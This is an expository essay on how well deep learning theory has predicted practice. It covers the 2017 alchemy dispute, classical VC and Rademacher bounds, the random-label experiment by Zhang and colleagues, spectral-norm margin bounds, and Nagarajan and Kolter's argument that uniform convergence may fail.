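# The predictive track record of deep learning theory

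## What a usable prediction is, and why theorists are asked for one

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks train and why they work on new data. Engineers developed these networks largely by trial and error, keeping the designs that worked and only sometimes finding out why. The theory has roots in the mid-twentieth century and now has a large literature, but it has had little influence on how people train networks. Even advocates such as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a physics-like theory of training is emerging, write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field.

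### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it. The input x is a list of numbers, say the pixel values of an image. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result (a common σ replaces negative numbers with zero). Two layers in a row give

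f(x; w) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where w stands for all the entries of the matrices and lists together. These entries are the weights, or parameters. The number of layers is the network's depth. Its width is the number of entries, or neurons, that a hidden layer (any layer before the last) passes on to the next.

At the start of training the weights are random, commonly draws from a normal distribution. A loss function L(w) measures how badly the network does on the training data, and gradient descent lowers the loss by small repeated steps:

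w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so subtracting a multiple of the gradient moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. The multiplier η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Learning rate, batch size, width, depth and the scale of the initial weights are hyperparameters, which practitioners must choose before training begins.

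As Simon and colleagues point out, experimenters can measure every weight, gradient and loss value, which is more than is possible in most sciences. Calculation fails because there are too many interacting parts and no simple mathematical description of natural data.

A low loss on the training data is worth little by itself, since a network might merely have memorized the examples. Practitioners therefore hold some examples back, and the error on those, the test error, estimates how the network will do on new data. Test error minus training error is the generalization gap. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, sets out the classical bookkeeping. Write R(f) for the error of a function f over the whole population of possible examples, and R̂(f) for its error on the training sample. Let f̂ be the trained network and f̄ some good reference network of the same kind. Then

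R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄)] + [R̂(f̄) − R(f̄)] + R(f̄)

The identity is trivial, since the added terms cancel, but it separates the sources of error. R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) is the generalization gap of the trained network. R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄) compares the trained network with the reference on the training data, and so measures how well the optimizer worked. R̂(f̄) − R(f̄) is also a gap between sample and population, but for the reference. The last term, R(f̄), is the approximation error, which even a good network of this kind cannot remove. Lawrence Chan, who came to deep learning as an undergraduate in 2016, recalls in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that "deep learning theory" then meant, roughly, trying to bound the generalization gap.

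The gap looked puzzling because modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and can fit the training data exactly. Elementary statistics suggests that a curve with more free coefficients than data points will run through every point and swing wildly in between. Andrew Gordon Wilson disputes that there was a puzzle. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a collection of researchers' opinions (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), he says that models with more parameters than data were common in nonparametric statistics, and that using the parameter count to judge generalization is an elementary mistake.

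Some theories concern the size of the loss and how it changes with scale. They use power laws, which are relations of the form L = a·N⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss and N might be the number of weights. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b log N, so a plot of log L against log N is a straight line with slope −b. If b were 0.1, each tenfold increase in N would lower the loss by about 21%.

Other theories replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over all possible weights. A prior p(w) assigns probabilities before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution after the data have come in. Suppose the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each of n correct answers. Bayes' rule then yields

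p(w | data) ∝ p(w) · exp(−nL(w))

so that, as n grows, the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss. SGD, however, does not by construction draw from this distribution. It stops at one particular setting of the weights, and a theorist who proves something about the posterior still owes an argument that training ends up in similar places.

### The alchemy dispute

Dissatisfaction with how poorly researchers understood deep learning became a public dispute in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google was accepting an award with Benjamin Recht for their 2007 paper at NIPS, the field's main conference (now NeurIPS). The news site Synced (2017) quotes the line people remembered, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) interprets this as a complaint about tricks that work well in practice but that researchers understand very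 poorly. *Science* (2018) reported that the audience gave a 40-second ovation.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought this happened because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it becomes practically important. He also thought Rahimi's complaint was dangerous. By his account, the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs because the networks had no guarantees of convergence, even though they worked.

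Within days of Rahimi's speech, he and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigor they meant above all better experiments, controlled like a physicist's, and "not more mathematical theories". In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi adds that the problem is in how the field is taught, because newcomers meet whole models that work as a block and get no small pieces to reason with. Meanwhile, an apparent instability of gradient descent that the speech had used as an example turned out to come from a change in rounding, which had turned an optimizer setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. The mistake weakens the speech a little but supports its thesis more, since without a controlled test it is hard to tell a software bug from a property of the algorithm.

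If LeCun's history is right and the artifact usually comes first, a young theory will mostly explain what engineers have already found, and theorists should not be faulted for that. But as Simon and colleagues note, thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engine efficiency. The historical argument is therefore a reason to give theorists time, but they should still be expected to get ahead of practice eventually.

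Six years on, the researchers in Goldblum and colleagues' collection still disagreed about how much progress theory had made. Zachary Lipton judged that it had not caught up with the deep learning of 2014, certainly not far enough to guide practitioners reliably. Preetum Nakkiran saw real progress, though it was less quantitative and less prescriptive than he had hoped, and he pointed out that the germ theory of disease is not a set of formulas either. Kyunghyun Cho was not sure there was much to complain about. In the early 1990s, researchers identified the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal fades as it passes through many layers, and designers can partly relieve it with connections that carry the signal past a layer. Part of this disagreement is over the word "understanding", which can mean anything from a diagnosis to a formula, so a claim to understanding is harder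 to check than a prediction.

The record of such predictions now also matters in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. In *Science of deep learning more tractably addresses the sharp left turn*, NickGabs argues that a science of neural networks is far more tractable than agent foundations, the study of idealized agents regardless of how they are built. The strength of that claim depends on the evidence that the science can find general principles.

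### Three questions for each case

The usefulness of a prediction depends on whether it was made before the experiment, whether it gave a number or only a direction, and whether it changed how someone trained a model. A theory can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

Timing matters because a theorist who already knows the answer can adjust the assumptions until they produce it. A retrodiction, which derives what experiments have already shown, is weaker evidence than a prior prediction, which the experiment might have refuted, but it is still evidence. General relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and this persuaded people because the theory had no adjustable parameter that Einstein could have tuned to fit it. The theory also describes how gravity slows clocks, an effect that satellite navigation has to correct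 for, and nobody had satellite navigation in mind when Einstein proposed it. A retrodiction should therefore be judged by how many free assumptions it needed and whether the theory later proved useful for anything else.

Numerical predictions matter because the direction of an effect is easy to get right. Almost any experiment would be consistent with the claim that "larger learning rates make training less stable". A short calculation gives a more precise prediction. If the loss is ½λw² for a single weight w, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves, then the gradient is λw and each step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). The weight approaches the minimum only if λ is below 2/η, and above that value it overshoots further each time. Simon and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Cohen and others tracked the sharpest curvature in real networks under gradient descent on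 the full training set. The curvature climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling over the longer run. The calculation gave the right threshold but was wrong about what happens there, and a directional claim would have revealed neither fact.

A generalization bound is a weaker kind of prediction because it only sets an upper limit on error. A bound of 100% holds for every classifier, so theorists call it vacuous.

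Use is the hardest of the three criteria to meet, and a theorem can be early, correct and quantitative without being useful. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989 that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Telgarsky describes a related construction with two hidden layers, which divides the input space into boxes of side at most δ and needs at least 1/δᵈ neurons when the input has d entries. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 entries, and δ = 0.1, the construction needs at least 10³⁰⁷² neurons. Nobody sizes a network this way, and Telgarsky calls such results "far from the practical picture".

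Evidence of use is also harder to find than evidence of a proof. In *Quick paper review* (2026), Chan reports, based on his conversations with deep learning engineers, that academic theories of training have not been useful for large language models. This is informed hearsay, and companies do not publish everything they do. A training recipe that includes the rule its designers followed is better evidence either way.

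A forecast can come true and save money without being a success for theory. Kepler's laws let an astronomer predict where Mars will be next year without any notion of gravity, because they summarize a measured regularity that continues. So far, the scaling laws of deep learning are mostly of this kind. Engineers fit a power law to small models and extend the line to a large one, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet robustly derive the exponent in advance across realistic settings. Such an extrapolation can be extremely useful, but it gives no account of when the line will bend or how different data would change its slope.

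Theory and common sense also sometimes arrive at the same rule, and then the theory deserves separate credit only for what the simpler argument does not supply. For example, practitioners who double the batch size often double the learning rate too. The simplest argument for this is that two successive steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ at learning rate η move the weights by η(g₁ + g₂) in total. If the first step barely changes the weights, a single step at rate 2η on the combined batch, whose gradient is the average (g₁ + g₂)/2, moves them by the same amount. Theorists have recovered the rule by treating SGD as a stochastic differential equation, which describes smooth motion with random jolts. Chan raises the same difficulty about the rules for scaling hyperparameters with width, which he thinks can be found by experiment or from simple toy models. For batch size, a candidate for separate credit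 came in 2022, when Malladi and colleagues extended the differential-equation treatment to adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight separately, and argued that their learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

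## Classical capacity bounds and the random-label experiment

Theorists tried to bound the generalization gap with tools from statistical learning theory, which is much older than the networks they wanted to explain. Its standard result gives an upper bound on the gap that depends on the capacity of the function class, the set of all functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights. Capacity is roughly the number of different patterns of labels those functions can fit.

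The theory assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from one distribution. Under this assumption, if a classifier is chosen before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on the population exceeds its error on n examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this is about half a percentage point. The guarantee does not apply to a classifier chosen after looking at the data, because it may only have memorized the examples.

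Uniform convergence avoids this problem by requiring training and population error to be close for every function in the class at once, so it does not matter which function training produces. For a class of k functions, the margin grows only modestly, to √(ln(k/δ)/2n). Infinite classes need a different measure of size.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

With two labels, +1 and −1, a class of functions shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label them, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the VC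 dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) repeats Vapnik's example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In the form that Telgarsky gives, every f in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

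R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2√(2·VC·ln(n+1)/n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where R is the error on the population and R̂ the error on the sample, as before. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the gap is at most about √(VC/n).

Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the inputs at hand, whereas VC dimension considers the worst possible set of points. Flip a fair coin for each input xᵢ and write the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then

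Rad = average over σ of [ max over h in the class of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

The sum measures how well the outputs of h agree with the coin flips. For each sequence of flips one takes the function that agrees best, and then averages over all sequences. A class with only one function scores 0, because that function cannot adapt to the flips. If outputs lie between −1 and +1, the highest possible score is 1. The bound replaces the VC term with twice this number:

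R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

Classical capacity bounds can be vacuous for real networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network has 1,649,402 weights and the training set has 50,000 images. The network's exact VC dimension is hard to determine, but it grows with the number of weights, so that number can stand in for it. (VC dimension is defined for two classes, but theorists have an analogue for more.) VC/n is then about 33 and its square root about 5.7, which is vacuous as a bound because the gap between training and test error cannot exceed 1. Including the constants and the logarithm raises the bound to about 53. Reducing √(VC/n) to 0.1 would take about 165 million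 images. The class is finite if a computer stores each weight in, say, 32 bits, but the margin for a finite class is still about 19, which is also vacuous.

### What practitioners heard and what they did

Bounds like these justified the usual advice on model size. A class that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise, so practitioners were told to look for the size in between where test error is lowest. Anyone who wanted a larger class was supposed to add regularization, which favours simpler functions even if they fit the training data less closely. Common methods are weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; and data augmentation, which adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the training images. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that designers did not put numbers into the bounds, which were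 too loose for that.

By the mid-2010s, practitioners had largely stopped trying to keep networks small. Chan recounts in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that networks with tens of millions of weights were by then solving problems on which other methods had made little progress, such as classifying photographs in the ImageNet contest. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Belkin and others that described the new best practice as using networks large enough for "effortless zero-loss training". The same paper reported that test error peaked for models only just large enough to fit their data. Practitioners continued to use regularizers widely.

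The early advice was that networks far larger than their data would overfit. This prediction was wrong for the networks that mattered most, but the theorems did not imply it, since a vacuous bound does not rule out a small error.

Theorists responded by looking for a measure of capacity other than size. According to Telgarsky, Peter Bartlett had already shown in 1996 that the norms of a network's weights (their overall magnitude) can vary, and generalization with them, while the architecture and its VC dimension stay fixed. In 2014 experiments, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro found that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks past the size needed for zero training error. In 2015 they published bounds that depend on the norms of the weight matrices.

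Hardt, Recht and Singer took a different approach in the same year, based on the stability of the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any test example by at most a small amount β, whatever the training set. The loss on a training example is then close to what it would have been if the algorithm had not trained on it, so the average gap between training and test loss is at most β. They proved that SGD is uniformly stable if its steps are few enough and small enough. Chan remembers the mood in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic.

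### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues adapted the randomization test from statistics. They copied the training set, replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, and trained the same networks with the same settings. A photograph of a dog might be labeled "airplane", and it kept that label throughout training. Because the labels were unrelated to the images, one might expect training to stall or at least become much slower.

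Training succeeded. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, of the small Inception, a small version of AlexNet (an earlier image network) and two plain networks, one with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and the other with one such layer.

| Network | Weights | True labels, regularized: test | True labels, unregularized: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
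| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, 1 × 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The regularized column gives results with weight decay and random cropping for Inception and AlexNet, and with weight decay alone for the plain networks. Without regularization, all four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random guessing would give 10% test accuracy.

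The table shows a second problem for explanations based on size. The plain network with three hidden layers has slightly more weights than Inception and fits the true training labels equally well, but its gap is 48 percentage points, compared with 14 for Inception. A bound based on the number of weights would be nearly the same for both networks.

As Zhang and colleagues raised the share of random labels from none to all, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks were therefore learning from the remaining correct labels while memorizing the random ones. Chan estimated from the curves that fitting took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long with random labels as with true ones.

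Zhang and colleagues also kept the original labels and corrupted the images instead. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, then shuffled each image differently, and finally replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted the data each time. The loss began to fall sooner with separately shuffled pixels or pure noise than with random labels. They suggest that noise images may lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would make it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

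The full-sized Inception V3, with no settings retuned for the task, reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels (1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes). Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance.

Regularization did little to prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, three of the four networks fitted at least 99% of the random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization is neither necessary for controlling the generalization error nor sufficient by itself. The CIFAR-10 results support this better than the ImageNet results do. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, removing regularization lowered test accuracy by at most about five points. On ImageNet with true labels, training accuracy was 92.18%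 and test accuracy 77.84% when data augmentation, dropout and weight decay were all used. Without any of them, the figures were 99.53% and 59.80%, so the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 40. Data augmentation accounted for most of the difference, since it alone brought test accuracy back to 72.95%. Because accuracy near 60% in 1,000 classes is still far above chance, regularization cannot be the main reason the network generalizes at all, but it clearly affects the size of the gap.

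### From random labels to a vacuous bound

The definition of Rademacher complexity closely resembles this experiment. In the two-label version, for which Zhang and colleagues say the same observations hold, the labels can be n coin flips σᵢ, each +1 or −1. If training reaches zero error, it has found a function h in the class with h(xᵢ) = σᵢ for every i. Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is then 1, and so is their average. No function can score higher, so the maximum over the class is 1 for this sequence of flips. If training succeeds for practically every sequence, the Rademacher complexity, which averages this maximum over sequences, is also about 1. Falling slightly short of zero error changes little, because a network that gets a share e of the labels wrong still scores 1 − 2e, or 0.98 when it misses one label in a hundred.

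With Rad near 1, the bound permits a gap of 200%. A slightly sharper version applies Rademacher complexity to the errors instead of the outputs. Errors take the values 0 and 1, half the spread of −1 and +1, so the complexity is about ½ and the bound comes to 100%, which is still vacuous. The VC bound is vacuous too, because a class that can match nearly every labelling of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of the same order as the number of images. More training data would not help as long as the network could memorize the added images too.

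Zhang and colleagues add a theorem on what even a small network can represent. For any n distinct points in d dimensions and any labels, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that fits them exactly. It has the form

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

with n terms. The d numbers in a turn each input into a single number a·x, and one can choose them so that no two inputs get the same value. Sort the inputs by that value. Put the threshold b₁ below the first, b₂ between the first and the second, and so on. The first input exceeds only b₁, so the output there depends on w₁ alone, and some w₁ gives the right label. The second input exceeds b₁ and b₂. With w₁ settled, w₂ can make up whatever difference is left, and the process continues to the last input. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, this takes 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The theorem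 guarantees only that such weights exist. Chan considers it rather superfluous next to the experiments, in which SGD actually found memorizing solutions in standard networks.

### What the experiment rules out

In the random-label experiment, SGD reached networks that memorized the random labels, with the same settings that produce good classifiers from true labels. This rules out a possible earlier defence of capacity bounds, that theorists were measuring the wrong class because SGD might only reach a small, well-behaved part of the functions a network can represent. The capacity of that part, called the effective capacity, might have been low.

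The argument extends to every bound that depends only on the function class, the sample size and properties of the algorithm that hold regardless of the data. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels. The small Inception had a gap of 90 points on random labels, so a valid bound must also allow a gap of about 90 points on true labels, where the actual gap was 14. The argument also applies to uniform stability, which is defined over all training sets. Hardt, Recht and Singer's bound depends on the number of training steps, so it can differ slightly between true and random labels, but a factor of 1.5 to 3.5 in training time is a weak basis for distinguishing a good classifier from a useless one. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) summarize the random-label result by saying that training performance may reveal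 "nothing at all" about test performance.

When a reader asked what result would have vindicated VC theory, Chan answered that the networks might have failed to fit random labels, at least on datasets of the size they could generalize from, or might have needed roughly a hundred times as many steps. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the tension with VC theory to earlier work, by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and others in 2014. But the random-label experiment made the tension much harder to attribute to a loose constant in a proof.

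The theorems remain true, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the conditions of these theorems are not met, and that a guarantee for every possible distribution may be unavailable even where a particular class suits a particular kind of data very well. The argument also does not rule out explanations that use the data or the trained weights. The 2015 norm bounds are partly of this kind, because a network that has memorized random labels might have larger weights than one that has learned from true labels.

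Zhang and colleagues have separate, weaker evidence against norms as an explanation of generalization. Some of it is the memorization under weight decay, and some comes from linear models with at least as many coefficients as examples. Such a model can fit any labels in infinitely many ways. SGD that starts from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the only exact fit of that form is the one with the smallest norm, so SGD finds that fit even without an added penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested a kernel method, which is a linear model built on a similarity function between images, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It fitted the training labels exactly and had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. A small norm therefore cannot be the whole explanation even in this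 simple case, though it may be part of one.

A reader of Chan's post objected that theorists already had the means to avoid the result. The standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, published in 2014, covers both nonuniform learning and PAC-Bayes bounds. In nonuniform learning one divides a huge class into subclasses H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, and gives each its own share δᵢ of the permitted failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in every Hᵢ then satisfies

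R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + εᵢ(n, δᵢ), where the δᵢ add up to at most δ

and εᵢ is small for simple subclasses. A function in a simple subclass gets a tight guarantee even though the whole class can memorize anything. PAC-Bayes bounds achieve something similar with probability distributions over the weights. On this view, the reader suggested, Zhang and colleagues had only shown that SGD regularizes implicitly, and theorists still had to find the right measure of complexity.

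This is logically correct, and it fits the limits that Chan himself puts on the refutation. But someone has to arrange the subclasses before seeing the data, and the bound is useful only if training on real photographs produces a network in an early subclass. In 2016 nobody had an arrangement that did this for large networks. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no one had yet discovered a precise measure under which such models are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues add a limit that no measure can remove. If the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs at a rate q, then a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it has. For cleanly labelled photographs q is small and this limit matters little, so the search for a better measure was still reasonable. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning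 (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which lists a series of attempts at tighter bounds since the original, several of them PAC-Bayes bounds.

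## Bounds computed from the trained network

The random-label experiment left open bounds that depend on the weights training actually produces. From 2017 on, theorists put much of their effort into bounds of roughly this form:

test error ≤ training error + C(w)/√n

Here n is the number of training examples and C(w) is computed from the trained weights w. The inequality must hold for every w at once, so this is still uniform convergence, but the permitted gap is now small for some networks and large for others.

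### Spectral norms and margins

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) bases C(w) on how much a network can amplify a change in its input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If a network has three layers with spectral norms 2, 3 and 1.5, and its nonlinearities never increase distances, the output moves at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 times as far as the input. This product is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot easily give different labels to nearly identical images.

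The Lipschitz constant means little by itself. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the constant and all the outputs, but changes no label. The bound therefore divides it by the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other class. For every margin γ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out constants and logarithms of the layer width,

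test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ‖X‖·R(w)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values. It grows like √n, so the middle term shrinks like 1/√n as long as R(w) and γ stay the same. R(w) is the spectral complexity:

R(w) = (Π ‖Aᵢ‖) · (Σ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The first factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms ‖Aᵢ‖. The second measures how far each weight matrix Aᵢ lies from a reference matrix Mᵢ that the theorist fixes before training, such as zero or the initial weights. The 2,1 norm is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows.

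Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using plain SGD and no regularization. The Lipschitz constant closely tracked the generalization gap. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the random-label margins were clearly smaller. By the same measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The measure could therefore be used to distinguish memorization from learning, which no classical capacity bound could do. Bartlett and colleagues used it to make these comparisons and did not present it as a numerical forecast of test error.

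Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by way of probability distributions. In the PAC-Bayes framework one fixes a prior distribution P over weights before seeing the data, adds random noise u to the trained weights w, and bounds the average error of the noisy network:

average test error ≤ average training error + 2√(2(KL + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1))

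KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of w + u is from the prior. If the prior and the noise are both normal with standard deviation σ, and the prior is centred on zero, KL equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²). More noise makes this term smaller, so the bound is tightest for a network whose weights can change a lot without raising its training error. Neyshabur and colleagues used the spectral norms and the margin to calculate how much noise is safe, and then removed the noise from the final statement.

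Both bounds multiply spectral norms across layers, so they grow exponentially with depth unless the norms stay close to 1. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that a revised version of Bartlett's bound is strictly better than theirs. They also say that a bound Dziugaite and Roy computed numerically that same year was much tighter than either.

### More data, larger bounds

A loose bound might still be informative if it rose and fell with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether the new bounds at least fell as the training set grew. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training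 examples with a margin of at least 10. The table gives the fitted power laws and what they imply for ten times as much data.

| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | divided by 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from initialization | at least n^0.4 | multiplied by 2.5 or more |
| Product of the spectral norms | about n | multiplied by 10 |
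| Both spectral bounds | at least n^0.68 | multiplied by 4.8 or more |

Without constants, the plotted bounds lay between roughly 10,000 and several hundred thousand, while a useful bound on an error rate must be below 1. They also grew with the number of training examples, n, which is a worse problem than their size because a theorist can hope to improve a constant. Theorists had replaced the parameter count, which does not depend on the data, with norms that grow as the training set does. The old VC bound, though loose, shrinks like 1/√n.

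The result depends on the training settings. Few practitioners use a batch size of 1, and with a batch size of 32 Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds fell as n^−0.23, while the test error fell faster, as n^−0.44. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, the bounds were almost flat (n^−0.066, against n^−0.35 for the test error). With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Small batches make the updates noisier, which moves the weights farther from their initial values. The bounds use this distance as a measure of complexity, so they rise even though the predictions get no worse.

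### A classifier that memorizes noise harmlessly

A poor choice of norms could explain these measurements, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked how tight any uniform convergence bound could be. They considered only the functions that training produces on a given distribution, all of which have tiny test error. No uniform convergence bound can be tighter than one for this minimal class. They then constructed a problem in which even that bound is nearly vacuous.

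The classifier is linear. Each input has a signal part x₁ with a few entries and a noise part x₂ with D entries, where D is much larger than n. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise entries are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is close to 32. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and outputs w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. A gradient step with learning rate 1, which increases y times the output on every example, gives

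w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ

On any input, the signal part then contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y, which has the correct sign. The noise part's contribution depends on the input.

- On a new input, x₂ is unrelated to w₂. Its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this is about 1, too little to overturn the signal's 4 except in fewer than one case in 10,000.
- On a training input, w₂ already contains yᵢx₂ᵢ, so the noise adds about 32yᵢ. Together with the signal this makes 36yᵢ, and the training error is zero.
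- Now copy the training set S, keep the signals and labels, and reverse the sign of every noise part. On this flipped set S′ the noise contributes about −32yᵢ, the total is −28yᵢ, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The classifier has memorized the noise in S, which is harmless on new data but makes it fail on S′, where that noise is flipped. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a fraction δ of all possible training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, S′ is as likely to be drawn as S, so the bound could not ignore the flipped version of every training set without ignoring nearly all training sets. For δ up to 1/4, there is always some S such that neither S nor S′ is ignored, the classifier trained on S has test error at most ε, and it misclassifies all of S′. Its test error and its error on S′ then differ by at least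 1 − ε, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

The example also reproduces the growing norms. The squared length of the weights is about 4n + 32n, so their length is about 6√n. A standard norm bound for linear classifiers divides this length by the margin times √n. The factors of √n cancel, so the bound does not change with the number of training examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter also looked for the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons and a more natural task. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. As the training set size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. This new set was again as likely to be drawn as the original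 training set, but the network misclassified every point in it. In two-dimensional slices, the decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Around points outside the training set, it mostly ran between the spheres, as it should.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD in general finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many small fluctuations near the training data, and that these fluctuations make uniform convergence fail. They prove this failure for the linear example and, in an appendix, for an infinitely wide network with an unusual nonlinearity. The evidence from the sphere experiment is measured rather than proved, and the claim remains a conjecture for ordinary networks on ordinary images. They also say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as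 weight decay, which most practitioners use.

### The one-sided escape

In the counterexample, the classifier has high error on S′ and low error on new data. This is the reverse of overfitting, in which training error is low and test error is high, so it is not a concern. The counterexample refutes only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between the errors in both directions. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error, would not have to account for S′.

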